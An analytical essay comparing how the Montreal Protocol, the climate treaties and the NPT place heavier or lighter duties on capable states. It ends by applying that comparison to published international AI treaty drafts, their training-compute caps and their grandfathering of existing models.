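The climate treaties limit emissions but ban nothing. The best example of a ban with heavier duties on capable states is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and has 198 parties. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1 January 1996, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 1 January 2010.

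Developing countries could use the later date if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person a year. The parties had first planned a gap of ten years, with final dates of 2000 and 2010. In 1992 they moved the developed countries' date forward by four years and left the other unchanged. Both groups ended up under the same prohibition, but it bound the more capable group first. A nuclear treaty on this model would have required the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm before anyone else.

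Developed countries also paid for developing countries to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the parties to the ozone treaty created a fund to cover developing countries' agreed incremental costs, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to another gas. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991–1993, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries such as China and India joined, which both soon did. The budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million. These sums are tiny compared with climate finance goals because climate law has to change most of the economy, not just a few industries.

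The Protocol has its own version of Article 4.7 and adds a procedure. Its Article 5 says that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on finance and technology from developed countries. A developing country that cannot comply despite taking all practicable steps, because the help was inadequate, may notify the secretariat. The parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and until then nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country over the failure it reported. All the parties decide, so neither the country that needs money nor the countries that owe it can settle the question alone.

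The parties staggered the deadlines again in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which took effect in 2019 and covers hydrofluorocarbons, the powerful greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. Developed countries must cut their use by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, must cut theirs by 80 per cent by 2045, and a smaller group, including India, must cut theirs by 85 per cent by 2047. For both CFCs and hydrofluorocarbons, industry had substitutes or could soon make them, so rich countries gave up fairly little by going first.

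## What have the heavier duties cost climate law in legitimacy?

The states that carry the burdens of climate law have objected to them most, and two of those states, the United States and Canada, have left climate agreements. Developing countries also have grievances, but theirs are about broken promises, mainly promises of money.

### The Senate's vote of 1997

In 1995 the parties to the Framework Convention agreed in Berlin to negotiate new emissions limits for developed countries only. On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against this plan. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, sponsored it. The resolution did not bind the president, but he needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.

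In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the U.S. Senate resolved that the United States should not sign an agreement that set new limits for developed countries unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period. The Senate also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

The senators expected developing countries' emissions to pass those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015, so they thought a treaty that exempted developing countries could not work. They also feared that the unequal treatment and the size of the cuts would hurt American jobs and trade. Hagel cited a draft study for the Department of Energy, which found that limits on six heavy industries would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement. This is an objection to the treaty's effectiveness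 as much as to its fairness, because if a steel mill closes in Ohio and an equally dirty one opens in Mexico, American emissions fall but the world's do not.

The Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows large disagreements behind the unanimous vote. Byrd thought that human activity was probably warming the planet, and he wanted a binding treaty. He objected that developing countries had received a "free pass", but he said that targets should depend on a country's level of development and that early ones could be modest. John Kerry of Massachusetts read "same compliance period" loosely enough to let a poor country take five years longer or more.

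Hagel, by contrast, called the science inconclusive and opposed international emissions trading, which Kerry expected to lower the cost. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) shows that Larry Craig of Idaho had also disputed the science when Byrd introduced the text in June. Kerry told the Senate that some of the sponsors "do not want any treaty".

Some opponents of climate policy thought the fairness complaint was a mistake. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Seizing the High Ground* warned that demanding cuts from every country concedes that global warming is a serious threat. That advice was useful only to people who would have rejected the treaty whatever China did.

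### Kyoto, Paris and the Convention

The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to Hagel and three other senators that he opposed the protocol because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would harm the economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President*, 2001). He cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus that Kyoto was unfair and ineffective. Two weeks later he announced that the United States would not implement it, according to a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation (Coon, *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol*, 2001).

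Bush's 80 per cent was a share of the world's population, not of its emissions. In the 1997 debate, Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky, who also opposed the treaty, had said that developed and developing countries emitted about equal amounts of carbon. *Look who's talking!*, from the Indian environmental group Centre for Science and Environment, replied to Bush that the populations he named contributed insignificantly to emissions. That was fair of India's emissions per person, but China's total emissions were already large.

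In the same letter, Bush refused to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants, reversing a campaign position, as Democracy Now!'s *Bush Backs Off Pledge to Regulate Carbon Dioxide from Power Plants* reported. He cited electricity prices, energy shortages in California and "incomplete" science. China's exemption had nothing to do with that decision, so he probably would also have rejected a Kyoto Protocol that bound China.

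Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and then left it. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, complained that the protocol did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Differentiation explains only China's case, since the United States had a target and refused it. Kent also said that Canada had fallen far behind because an earlier government did nothing for years, and that it would now have to cut emissions drastically or transfer $14 billion to other countries (full statement in Maclean's, *Canada out of Kyoto*). The withdrawal took effect sixteen days before Canada's target period ended. Japan and Russia had also refused new Kyoto commitments, according to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011), but they did not withdraw.

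Kent wanted a treaty with binding commitments for all major emitters. Canada later joined the Paris Agreement, under which every party makes a pledge. At the UN climate conference of November 2026, it reaffirmed its plans to fund poorer countries, according to Mint's *COP31's failure*. Canada seems willing to carry a heavier duty when other large emitters have duties too. But Paris also lets Canada choose its own target, so the lower cost may explain its membership just as well.

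The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice. President Obama joined in 2016, President Trump announced the first exit in 2017, and President Biden reversed it on his first day in office, according to *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* ("COP30 strengthened multilateralism, says Corrêa do Lago") in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. The dates below come from that article and from the formal notices, including the United Nations' *Canada* (2011).

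| Agreement | State | What it did | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | United States | Signed but never ratified | Never a party |
| Kyoto Protocol | Canada | Gave notice on 15 December 2011 | Out since 15 December 2012 |
| Paris Agreement | United States | Left in November 2020, returned in February 2021, gave notice again on 27 January 2025 | Out since 27 January 2026 |
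| Framework Convention | United States | Gave notice on 27 February 2026 | Still a party, until 27 February 2027 |

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the Convention, according to *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026), a statement by WRI, an environmental research institute. The order followed a review to identify those "contrary to the interests of the United States", Scientific American reported. According to a news report on the website of SEEC, a group of House Democrats, the White House said that such bodies conflict with American "sovereignty and economic strength", and Trump has called global warming a "con job".

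The United States remains bound by the Convention's duties, including those to pay, until February 2027, but it sent no delegation to the 2026 conference. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that Democratic politicians who went anyway promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". Only parties to the Convention may join the Agreement, so a president taking office in 2029 would have to bring the country back into both.

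### Lists that stay the same while countries change

The Senate had a good point about the Convention's lists of countries, which were already out of date after five years. Its resolution described Annex I as the former Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and the OECD (a group of mostly rich market economies). It then named Mexico and South Korea among the developing countries, although Mexico had joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996.

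South Korea's income per person is now close to Japan's. Japan had a Kyoto target and has a treaty duty to fund poorer countries. South Korea never had a Kyoto target and has no such duty under the Convention.

The same problem arose with China's emissions. Byrd warned that they would pass those of the United States by 2015, and they did so around 2006. When the first Kyoto period began in 2008, China, the largest emitter, had no binding target because it was classed as a developing country, and the United States, the second largest, had none because it had not ratified.

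A fixed list is hard to correct because a state can refuse to move to a category with heavier duties and has little reason to agree. Cyprus and Malta moved to Annex I only after joining the European Union. A test based on income or emissions could move states automatically, but it would also cause disputes. A state just below the threshold would have a reason to contest the figures, and a test of total emissions would treat a populous poor country like a small rich one.

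The Paris Agreement dropped the annexes but kept the words "developed" and "developing" without defining them, and governments now argue over which countries belong in each group. According to Dbouk's ReliefWeb article, European governments want other countries that can afford it to help pay for climate finance, but a bloc called the Like-Minded Developing Countries resists. The bloc includes China and Saudi Arabia (Dinakar, 2026, *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*). Greece is on the list of states that must pay, but Saudi Arabia, which has a higher income per person, is not.

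### Unfairness, cost, politics and doubt

Domestic politics and doubt about climate change explain the American exits from Paris and the Convention far better than differentiation does. If unequal treatment were the main reason, a treaty with less of it should have kept the United States in. The Paris Agreement came much closer than Kyoto to what Byrd had asked for, since every party has to make a pledge. Yet the United States joined, left, rejoined and left again as the presidency changed hands, while the text stayed the same. Trump complained in 2017 that Paris favoured China and India, but Biden accepted the same terms four years later.

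Differentiation mattered more between 1997 and 2001, when it gave senators who believed in climate change and senators who did not a reason to vote together. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, so the exemption for developing countries was enough to prevent US ratification of Kyoto. The Senate might still have rejected Kyoto without the exemption. Byrd and Kerry might have supported a treaty with modest targets for China, but Hagel would still have objected to the science, the cost and the loss of sovereignty, and nobody knows how many of the 95 senators agreed with him.

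Cost and the absence of large emitters seem to have mattered most in Canada's decision to leave. Canada would have had much less reason to leave two weeks before the deadline if it had been on course to meet its target.

Most states with heavy duties have stayed. The European Community accepted one of Kyoto's deeper cuts, and its members remain in Paris. André Corrêa do Lago, who presided over the 2025 climate conference, said in Antalya that no other country had left Paris or asked to leave the Convention since the American decision, according to Folha de Pernambuco. The loss is still serious. Kent said in 2011 that Kyoto had covered less than 30 per cent of global emissions and would now cover less than 13 per cent. He was defending his own country's exit, but the refusals by Japan and Russia make such a fall plausible.

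### The complaint from poorer states

By the official count, developed countries reached the promised $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late. In 2024, governments set the $300 billion goal and endorsed a wider ambition of $1.3 trillion a year. Two years later, they were still arguing over who should pay and in what form. Public climate finance pledged to developing countries has fallen by more than 70 per cent in two years, according to Haberler's *ABD federal hükümeti COP31'e katılmıyor, finansmanda son 2 yılda %70 düşüş hesaplandı* (2026) ("US federal government not attending COP31; finance estimated to have fallen 70% in two years").

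Whether the money comes as grants or loans matters as much as the total. A country that receives a $100 million grant for sea walls owes nothing, but if it borrows that sum commercially, it has to repay it with interest. Several developed countries want private capital and development banks to supply more of the money, while India and others want clearer rules on what developed countries themselves must provide. An opinion article in Mint that takes the developing countries' side argues that raising capital is not the same as giving support.

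These disputes came to a head at COP31, the climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, where Ghana's environment minister said, "We didn't come here to beg." The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had declared talks on new money "dead in the water" before most delegates arrived. The first draft of the main decision included $120 billion a year by 2035 to help countries adapt to climate change, but the second dropped it. The Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal* reports that the final draft recalled the duty to pay under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement but gave no new figure.

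India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, said the text diluted developed countries' historical responsibility. It asked whose emissions had used up the world's carbon budget, the total that people can emit before warming passes an agreed limit.

The conference ended without adopting the main decision, but mostly because of a dispute over fossil fuels. The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final draft because it did not mention fossil fuels, and Russia had ruled out any mention of them, according to Bloomberg's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026). India and China were ready to accept the draft despite their reservations. So were many other developing countries, although they thought it weak on finance, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*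 (2026). Hoekstra denied that money had caused the failure.

The two grievances also did not divide the conference neatly into rich and poor countries. A coalition led by France and Panama wanted both explicit language on fossil fuels and stronger promises of finance, according to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*. Panama's environment minister said oil producers were holding countries like his hostage.

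Poorer states have therefore protested without leaving the treaty or blocking it. They would gain little by leaving, because the treaty gives them lighter duties and promises them money. Their distrust is more likely to show when others ask them for something new. At Antalya, India and others resisted a global target for electricity use, partly because they were wary of having another target imposed on them.

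American senators wanted developing countries to do more before the United States accepted limits. Developing countries want the opposite remedy, which is for rich countries to carry out the duties they already have. A concession to either side is likely to annoy the other.

### Would most states have joined without it?

Defenders of differentiation say that the climate treaties could not have existed without it. Dbouk argues that governments could adopt the Paris Agreement only because it combined rising ambition for all states with lighter duties and support for states with fewer resources. Because the talks run by consensus, he sees equity as politically necessary to keep states committed, as well as a moral claim.

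The best evidence for this comes from opponents of Kyoto. Ford told the Senate that negotiators had given in to a demand by China and other developing countries for an exemption, and Byrd said that China steadfastly refused any binding obligation. If they were right, no draft could have satisfied both the Senate and China in 1997, because the Senate insisted on Chinese commitments that China would not make. China and India also had a reasonable case for accepting obligations later, since the average American then emitted roughly twenty times as much carbon dioxide as the average Indian.

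This defence is a better argument for lighter duties than for no target at all. Kyoto's wide membership did not show that its members would limit their emissions, and developing countries had already accepted more than Kyoto required of them when they joined the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs. The Berlin decision had kept Byrd's idea of modest first targets that rose over time out of the Kyoto talks. The Paris Agreement later came close to that idea, and China, which had refused any binding limit in 1997, now has to submit a pledge every five years.

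## Can each treaty be read as an instance of the other pattern?

Some diplomats argue that the NPT, like climate law, puts the heaviest burden on its most capable parties, because the five nuclear-weapon states built the weapons and can dismantle them. Critics of the Kyoto Protocol argue that it favoured large emitters, because each capped state's allowance depended on its 1990 emissions. Both arguments are partly right, but they don't change either treaty's overall pattern.

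### Do all parties share the duty to disarm?

In *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan objects to the usual account of the NPT, in which the five nuclear-weapon states disarm and the other parties accept inspection. He points out that Article VI and the article on peaceful nuclear energy apply to every party, and infers that states without nuclear weapons also have responsibilities for disarmament.

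Sagan's main example is the production of reactor fuel. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a country with such a plant could make a weapon soon after deciding to. He cites a warning from Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, that another 20 or 30 states could gain this ability. The five would be reluctant to give up their last warheads if that happened. Sagan concludes that negotiating international control of fuel production is an essential part of what non-nuclear-weapon states owe under Article VI.

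Sagan also wants all states to pay more for IAEA inspections and for research on how to verify disarmament, which Norway was already doing with Britain. In his view, American allies should strengthen their conventional forces so that they depend less on American nuclear weapons. Future sales of sensitive plants should require a buyer that leaves the NPT to close the plant and return the technology. The five nuclear-weapon states should also accept that inspectors will eventually cover all their power and fuel plants, and should take the first steps toward relying less on nuclear weapons.

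Dhanapala, who had presided over the 1995 conference, replied in 2010 by asking whether an elephant and an ant can share responsibility for their jungle, and whether the industrialised West and the Maldives can share responsibility for climate change. Western pollution helped to cause the warming, while the Maldivians, who live by fishing and tourism, could lose their islands to it. He argued that "the polluter pays" applies to nuclear weapons too, and that the five nuclear-weapon states and their allies have more responsibility because they have more capability. Climate law bases heavier duties on the same two grounds, past conduct and present means.

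He also objected that most of the new duties would fall on states that had kept their promises, while the five had not kept theirs. "An inherently discriminatory treaty cannot be strengthened by further discrimination," he wrote. Developing countries already complained that the IAEA spent too much on inspection and too little on helping them use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. But Dhanapala accepted that non-nuclear-weapon states also have work to do, such as ratifying the nuclear test ban and the Additional Protocol.

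The comparison with polluters fits the five nuclear-weapon states better than it fits the other parties. Climate law gives lighter duties to states with less responsibility, and the Maldives, for example, has no cap on its emissions. Under the NPT, however, the Maldives may not have any nuclear weapons, which is a stricter rule than the five must follow. This strengthens Dhanapala's complaint but weakens his analogy.

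Small states also matter more to the NPT than to climate law. If the Maldives doubled its emissions, the effect on the climate would be too small to measure, but a single Maldivian nuclear weapon would alarm every government around the Indian Ocean. Sagan is therefore right that the five nuclear-weapon states cannot disarm completely unless all other states refrain from acquiring nuclear weapons. But non-nuclear-weapon states already do so under inspection, and he has to show that they owe more.

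The non-nuclear-weapon states also differ in capability. Japan, Germany, Brazil and the Netherlands all enrich uranium, so if duties depend on means, they have greater duties than the Maldives. Dhanapala partly accepts this when he counts the allies of the five nuclear-weapon states among the more capable states. His principle leads to a scale of duties, but the NPT has only two classes of states.

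In *Shared Responsibilities, Shared Rights*, Achilles Zaluar, a Brazilian diplomat giving his personal views, objects that on Sagan's reasoning non-nuclear-weapon states would have to do whatever the five nuclear-weapon states found helpful, because otherwise the five would be less likely to disarm. He is right that a measure's usefulness does not make it a legal duty. Control of fuel production could be one of the "effective measures" that Article VI mentions, but the article does not require any particular measure. Sagan's reasoning would also let non-nuclear-weapon states demand anything that made them more willing to accept inspection.

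Zaluar also denies that fuel plants lead to bombs. He thinks that governments that want a bomb build the plants, and that nobody worries about the Dutch or Canadian nuclear industries because those countries have no reason to want a bomb. This is less convincing as a guide to the future, because a later government may inherit the plants and want a bomb.

Even so, Zaluar calls shared responsibility the right approach. Shaker takes a similar position in *Shared, But Not Equal Responsibilities*. He wants non-nuclear-weapon states to have a larger part in disarmament talks, but says the five nuclear-weapon states have more duties, both to disarm and to share peaceful technology. He would leave the right to withdraw as it is, because he regards it as a safety valve, and would penalise only states that break the treaty before they leave.

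Harald Müller's proposal in *The Common Project of Nuclear Abolition* comes closest to satisfying both sides. Müller represented Germany in an IAEA expert group, which concluded in 2005 that a ban on national fuel plants would change the bargain of the NPT. He thinks non-nuclear-weapon states would agree to such a ban only if it also bound the five nuclear-weapon states and came with further disarmament. A treaty to end the production of bomb material might have to come first. Because the new limit would apply to everyone, it would not add to the discrimination that Dhanapala complained of. But it would require much more of the five than Sagan asked of them, and Zaluar expected them to refuse to give up national control of their plants.

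Dhanapala is right that the five nuclear-weapon states should do most of the work, because only they can dismantle their own warheads. But in his reply he does not explain what would persuade them to dismantle their last warheads while other states could quickly build some.

### How governments divide the duties

Some governments now describe the NPT in the language of climate law. The Permanent Mission of Iran in Geneva has called nuclear disarmament a "Common but Differentiated Responsibility of all States Parties, especially the nuclear-weapon States".

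Megan Dee, who teaches international politics at the University of Stirling, studied how widespread such language is in *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT* (2025), written for the British think tank BASIC. She attended the meeting held in New York from 28 April to 9 May 2025 to prepare for the 2026 review conference, and collected the speeches, working papers and national reports. In them she found 330 uses of the words "responsible", "irresponsible", "responsibility" and "responsibilities", which she sorted by meaning and by the states to which speakers assigned each duty.

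Speakers referred to the collective responsibilities of all parties about as often as to the special responsibilities of the five. They divided the duties roughly as follows:

- All parties should work for disarmament, prevent the use of nuclear weapons and uphold the treaty.
- The five should disarm under Article VI, report on their arsenals, reduce the risk of nuclear war and address the harm from their nuclear tests.
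- The United States and Russia should make the largest cuts, because they have the largest arsenals.
- States that host American weapons or rely on American nuclear protection should report on what they do and explain how it complies with the treaty.
- The nine states that are holding up the test ban treaty should ratify it.

The pattern is not new. *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer* (Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues, 2024), written for the same think tank, examined statements at NPT meetings from 2000 to 2023 and found that parties typically assign special responsibilities to the two largest nuclear powers, to the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, and to states under American nuclear protection. The European Union and Turkey, for example, both said in 2022 that the states with the largest arsenals had a special responsibility to disarm.

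Nuclear-weapon states also use such arguments against each other. At the 2025 meeting, China said that the United States and Russia should first make deep, verifiable and irreversible cuts, so that the other nuclear-weapon states could join later. The United States wanted China to join arms control talks and explain its nuclear build-up. China and the United States had disagreed in much the same way over Kyoto. In both fields, China argues that more capable states should have heavier duties, though it is one of the five states privileged by the nuclear treaty.

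Kiribati, a Pacific island state where Britain and the United States tested nuclear weapons, applied the polluter argument most literally. It told the meeting that nuclear justice centres on the nuclear-weapon states accepting responsibility for the harm they have caused. Other parties called for the states that carried out tests to clean up contaminated land and pay compensation. These duties would be based on past damage, as some climate duties are.

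The study shows what governments say, which is weaker evidence than the duties they accept. Dee notes that the five may reject duties other states assign to them. She wrote the paper for a workshop hosted by the British Foreign Office, and in it she recommends a method of dialogue that BASIC has promoted since 2020, so she had some reason to present the language of responsibility as promising. But she also reports its failures. Of the 34 uses of "irresponsible", all but a few concerned Russia's nuclear threats, and a diplomat told her that such words just deepen division.

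The legal basis also differs. The climate treaties themselves give developed countries heavier duties, while Article VI of the NPT uses the same words for every party. Parties that say the five nuclear-weapon states have special duties are mostly describing how they think the treaty ought to work.

### Kyoto's allowances for large emitters

Kyoto set each target as a percentage of past emissions, usually those of 1990, so a state that had emitted a lot received a large allowance.

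Kyoto capped emissions for both Australia and Switzerland, but it allowed Australia to increase its emissions by 8 per cent and required Switzerland to cut by 8 per cent. In 1990, Australia had about 17 million people and emitted about 550 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, or about 32 tonnes per person. Switzerland had about 6.7 million people and emitted about 53 million tonnes, or about 8 tonnes per person. Measured against their 1990 populations, the caps allowed Australia about 35 tonnes per person and Switzerland about 7.

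Before Kyoto, the average Australian emitted four times as much as the average Swiss person, and the treaty allowed the average Australian almost five times as much. Part of that increase came from Australia's lenient target, but identical percentage targets would not have closed the gap. If both states had cut by 5 per cent, Australia would still have been allowed four times as much per person, about 31 tonnes compared with 7.5.

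Critics call this grandfathering. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi made an early version of the objection in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), six years before Kyoto. They criticised the World Resources Institute's calculation of each country's contribution to global warming. Oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit, and the institute had credited this absorption to countries in proportion to their emissions, so the largest emitters received the largest credits. Agarwal and Narain argued that everyone has an equal claim to the oceans and the atmosphere, and that the credits should therefore depend on population.

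Suppose two countries with equal populations emit 90 and 10 units, and nature absorbs 50 of the total. If credits for that absorption follow emissions, the countries receive 45 and 5 and remain responsible for 45 and 5 units of the excess. If the credits follow population, each country receives 25, so the first is 65 units over its share and the second is 15 under, having contributed nothing to the excess. Agarwal and Narain called the institute's approach environmental colonialism.

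An equal allowance per person would also have caused problems under Kyoto. If Australia and Switzerland had divided their combined allowance by population, each would have received about 27 tonnes per person. Australia would have had to cut its emissions by 16 per cent, while Switzerland would have received more than three times what it emitted and could have sold the rest. If Kyoto had instead limited both to the Swiss level of 7 tonnes per person, Australia would have had to cut its emissions by more than three-quarters in about two decades. It could hardly have replaced its coal-fired power stations that fast, and it would probably not have joined.

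Defenders of a percentage cut can argue that it measures effort, because each state must change by a certain proportion from where it starts. This is a good reason to start from past emissions but a weaker reason to keep using them, since a state can replace its power stations over time. Kyoto's first allowances covered only 2008–2012, so the parties had to negotiate again for the next period, whereas the NPT's cut-off date does not expire.

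The 1990 baseline gave some states a clear advantage. The economies of Russia and Ukraine shrank sharply after the Soviet Union broke up, so their emissions fell far below their 1990 levels without any climate policy. Because Kyoto based their allowances on their high Soviet-era emissions, both had large surpluses that they could sell to other states with targets.

Grandfathering does not make Kyoto as a whole a treaty of privilege, because it favoured some capped states over others. Australia had more room than Switzerland but still had a limit, while India had no limit on its emissions. Agarwal and Narain's objection would apply fully if a later treaty capped India at a percentage of its own low past emissions, so India had good reason to be wary of any cap based on past levels. India already faces the equivalent in the NPT because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off date.

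### The two systems compared

| | NPT | Climate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| How the categories are set and changed | By a nuclear test before 1967. A change needs an amendment, which any of the five can block. | By lists dating from 1992 in the Convention. A state can refuse to move. Paris has no lists. |
| What the capable states do | Keep their weapons and owe negotiations on disarmament | Cut emissions first or more deeply, and fund others |
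| Whether one side's duty depends on the other's performance | No | Yes, in Article 4.7 of the Convention, which ties poorer states' action to funding |
| Who inspects whom | The IAEA inspects all peaceful nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states, but only selected sites in the five | Experts review reports from all parties, with allowances for the poorest |
| Who can leave, and with what effect | Any party, at three months' notice. A non-nuclear-weapon state becomes free to build a bomb, which endangers its neighbours. | Any party, at a year's notice. A rich state takes its pledged cuts and money with it. |
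| Who feels wronged | Mainly non-nuclear-weapon states | Some rich states, over cost and exempt rivals, and poorer states, over unpaid promises |

Both systems lose trust when capable states break their promises. In 2024 New Zealand submitted a paper to an NPT meeting on behalf of itself, Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa. Its title, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee*, blames the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm for contributing to "unprecedented levels of nuclear risk". Poorer states make a similar complaint about unpaid climate finance. In both cases the capable states promised to act later, and the other parties could not make them do so.

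The disappointed states rarely leave either system, because they would usually be worse off outside it. Instead, they refuse new duties, as Brazil has done with the Additional Protocol and as India and others did with a global electricity target.

The capable states behave differently in the two systems. All five nuclear-weapon states have stayed in the NPT and kept their special status despite neglecting Article VI. In climate law, Canada withdrew from Kyoto and the United States from Paris. Domestic politics largely explains the American withdrawals, but Canada left when it faced a large bill for missing its target.

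Canada's departure suggests that a heavy obligation with real consequences for failing to meet it can drive out the states it is meant to bind, but Canada is only one case. Most states with Kyoto targets stayed, including Austria and Japan, which bought allowances from abroad to comply.

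## Which pattern do published drafts of an AI treaty follow?

Most AI treaty drafts that researchers have published apply the same training rule to every party, which puts the heaviest burden on the states whose companies train the largest models. Some drafts also give those states privileges, mainly in voting and in the right to keep models that nobody else may build.

### The drafts and their thresholds

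The most detailed draft is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to control it. It would ban every party from new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a ban at the same level, with regulation from 10²¹ FLOP upwards.

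Other proposals would let frontier training continue under supervision. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a "conditional" treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits, and governments would have to pause a model's development if the auditors found the risk unacceptable. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Its members would sell advanced AI chips in large quantities only to countries that meet international safeguards. He proposes no ceiling on training, and treats 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for closer scrutiny.

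The table applies the five-part test to these proposals. The words in brackets describe the position of the states that lead in AI.

| | The institute's draft | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a state may do | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP (burden), but existing models stay in use (privilege) | No training, possession or use above 10²⁴ FLOP (burden) | Large-scale training only with audits (burden) | Large-scale training only under safeguards (burden) |
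| Who inspects it | American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized runs everywhere (privilege) | An agency that the parties have yet to negotiate (neither) | Safety institutes, which mostly rich states have (light privilege) | An international agency (neither) |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto (privilege) | All parties meet yearly to review the thresholds (neither) | Safety institutes (light privilege) | Probably American allies (privilege for them) |
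| Who pays | The United States and China fund the coalition (burden) | No rule on costs | No rule on costs | No fixed payments |
| When duties begin | 120 days to declare large chip clusters, for all (neither) | 60 days after the second ratification, or 30 days after a later party joins (neither) | No dates | Importers must comply before they get chips (privilege for suppliers) |

The institute's draft gives every party the same 120 days to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared site. That would be a huge task for the United States but a small one for Fiji.

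### Existing models

The 10²⁴ FLOP cap has no exception for the United States or China, and it is below the compute used to train some near-frontier models of 2025. According to the institute's draft, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. The coalition's technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, but either the US or the Chinese government could veto them.

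The agreement is less strict about models that already exist when it enters into force. Their owners may keep using them, whatever their size, and may train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. This is grandfathering, because what a company may run depends on what it had built by that date. When the technical body tests a model, other parties cannot access it unless the owner agrees.

The drafters leave existing models alone because developers have published the weights of many large models (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a model), so no government could stop people from using them. This reasoning is right for published models but does not cover a closed model that only its owner can run. Inspectors would already be watching the data centre that holds it, so they could check that the owner had switched it off. For closed models, the drafters have to rely on their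 other aim of preserving the benefits of AI that they consider safe. Those benefits would go first to the owners and their customers.

The drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. That treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of warships, but the institute's draft does not require anyone to scrap a model.

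Article II of Miotti's draft goes further and prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. A state that joined would have to make its companies delete any larger models. A reader could easily miss this, because the paper's summary mentions only a ban on development. The rule removes the privilege that the institute's draft creates, but it would require the leading states to give up valuable property at once. The nuclear ban treaty has a similar requirement, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

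### Three states and three rules

The invented states Norland and Sudia can show what such rules cost, with a third state, Estria, between them. Norland's largest training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 125 times as much as Estria's, at 4 × 10²⁴. Sudia has never trained a large model. They are considering three possible rules:

- Under a cap, nobody may start a new run above 10²⁴ FLOP, but everyone keeps existing models.
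- Under a freeze, nobody may exceed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run so far.
- Under a licence, only developers that have already passed 10²⁴ FLOP may train above that level.

| | Norland | Estria | Sudia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap: loss now | New runs shrink to 1/500 of its largest | New runs shrink to a quarter of its largest | None |
| Cap: future option lost | Building a larger model | Catching up with Norland | Building a model as large as Estria's or Norland's |
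| Freeze: loss now | Any larger run it was about to start | None | None |
| Freeze: future option lost | Building a larger model | Overtaking Norland in size | Overtaking Norland in size |
| Licence: loss now | None | None | None |
| Licence: future option lost | None | None | Training any model above 10²⁴ FLOP |

Sudia loses nothing now under any of the rules, but they differ greatly in what they would let it do later, which a negotiator who counted only present losses would miss. The licence follows the NPT's pattern most closely because it turns past conduct into a permanent right. It also makes Estria's position depend on where the drafters draw the line. If the line were at 10²⁵ FLOP, Estria would have no licence and would have to stop once its runs had grown two and a half times.

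If the freeze caps every state at Norland's level, the states behind could still catch up. Estria would take about three and a half years if its runs doubled in size every six months, as frontier runs have. But "freeze" could also mean that no state may exceed its own largest run. That would hold Estria at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Sudia at zero, while Norland could keep training at 5 × 10²⁶.

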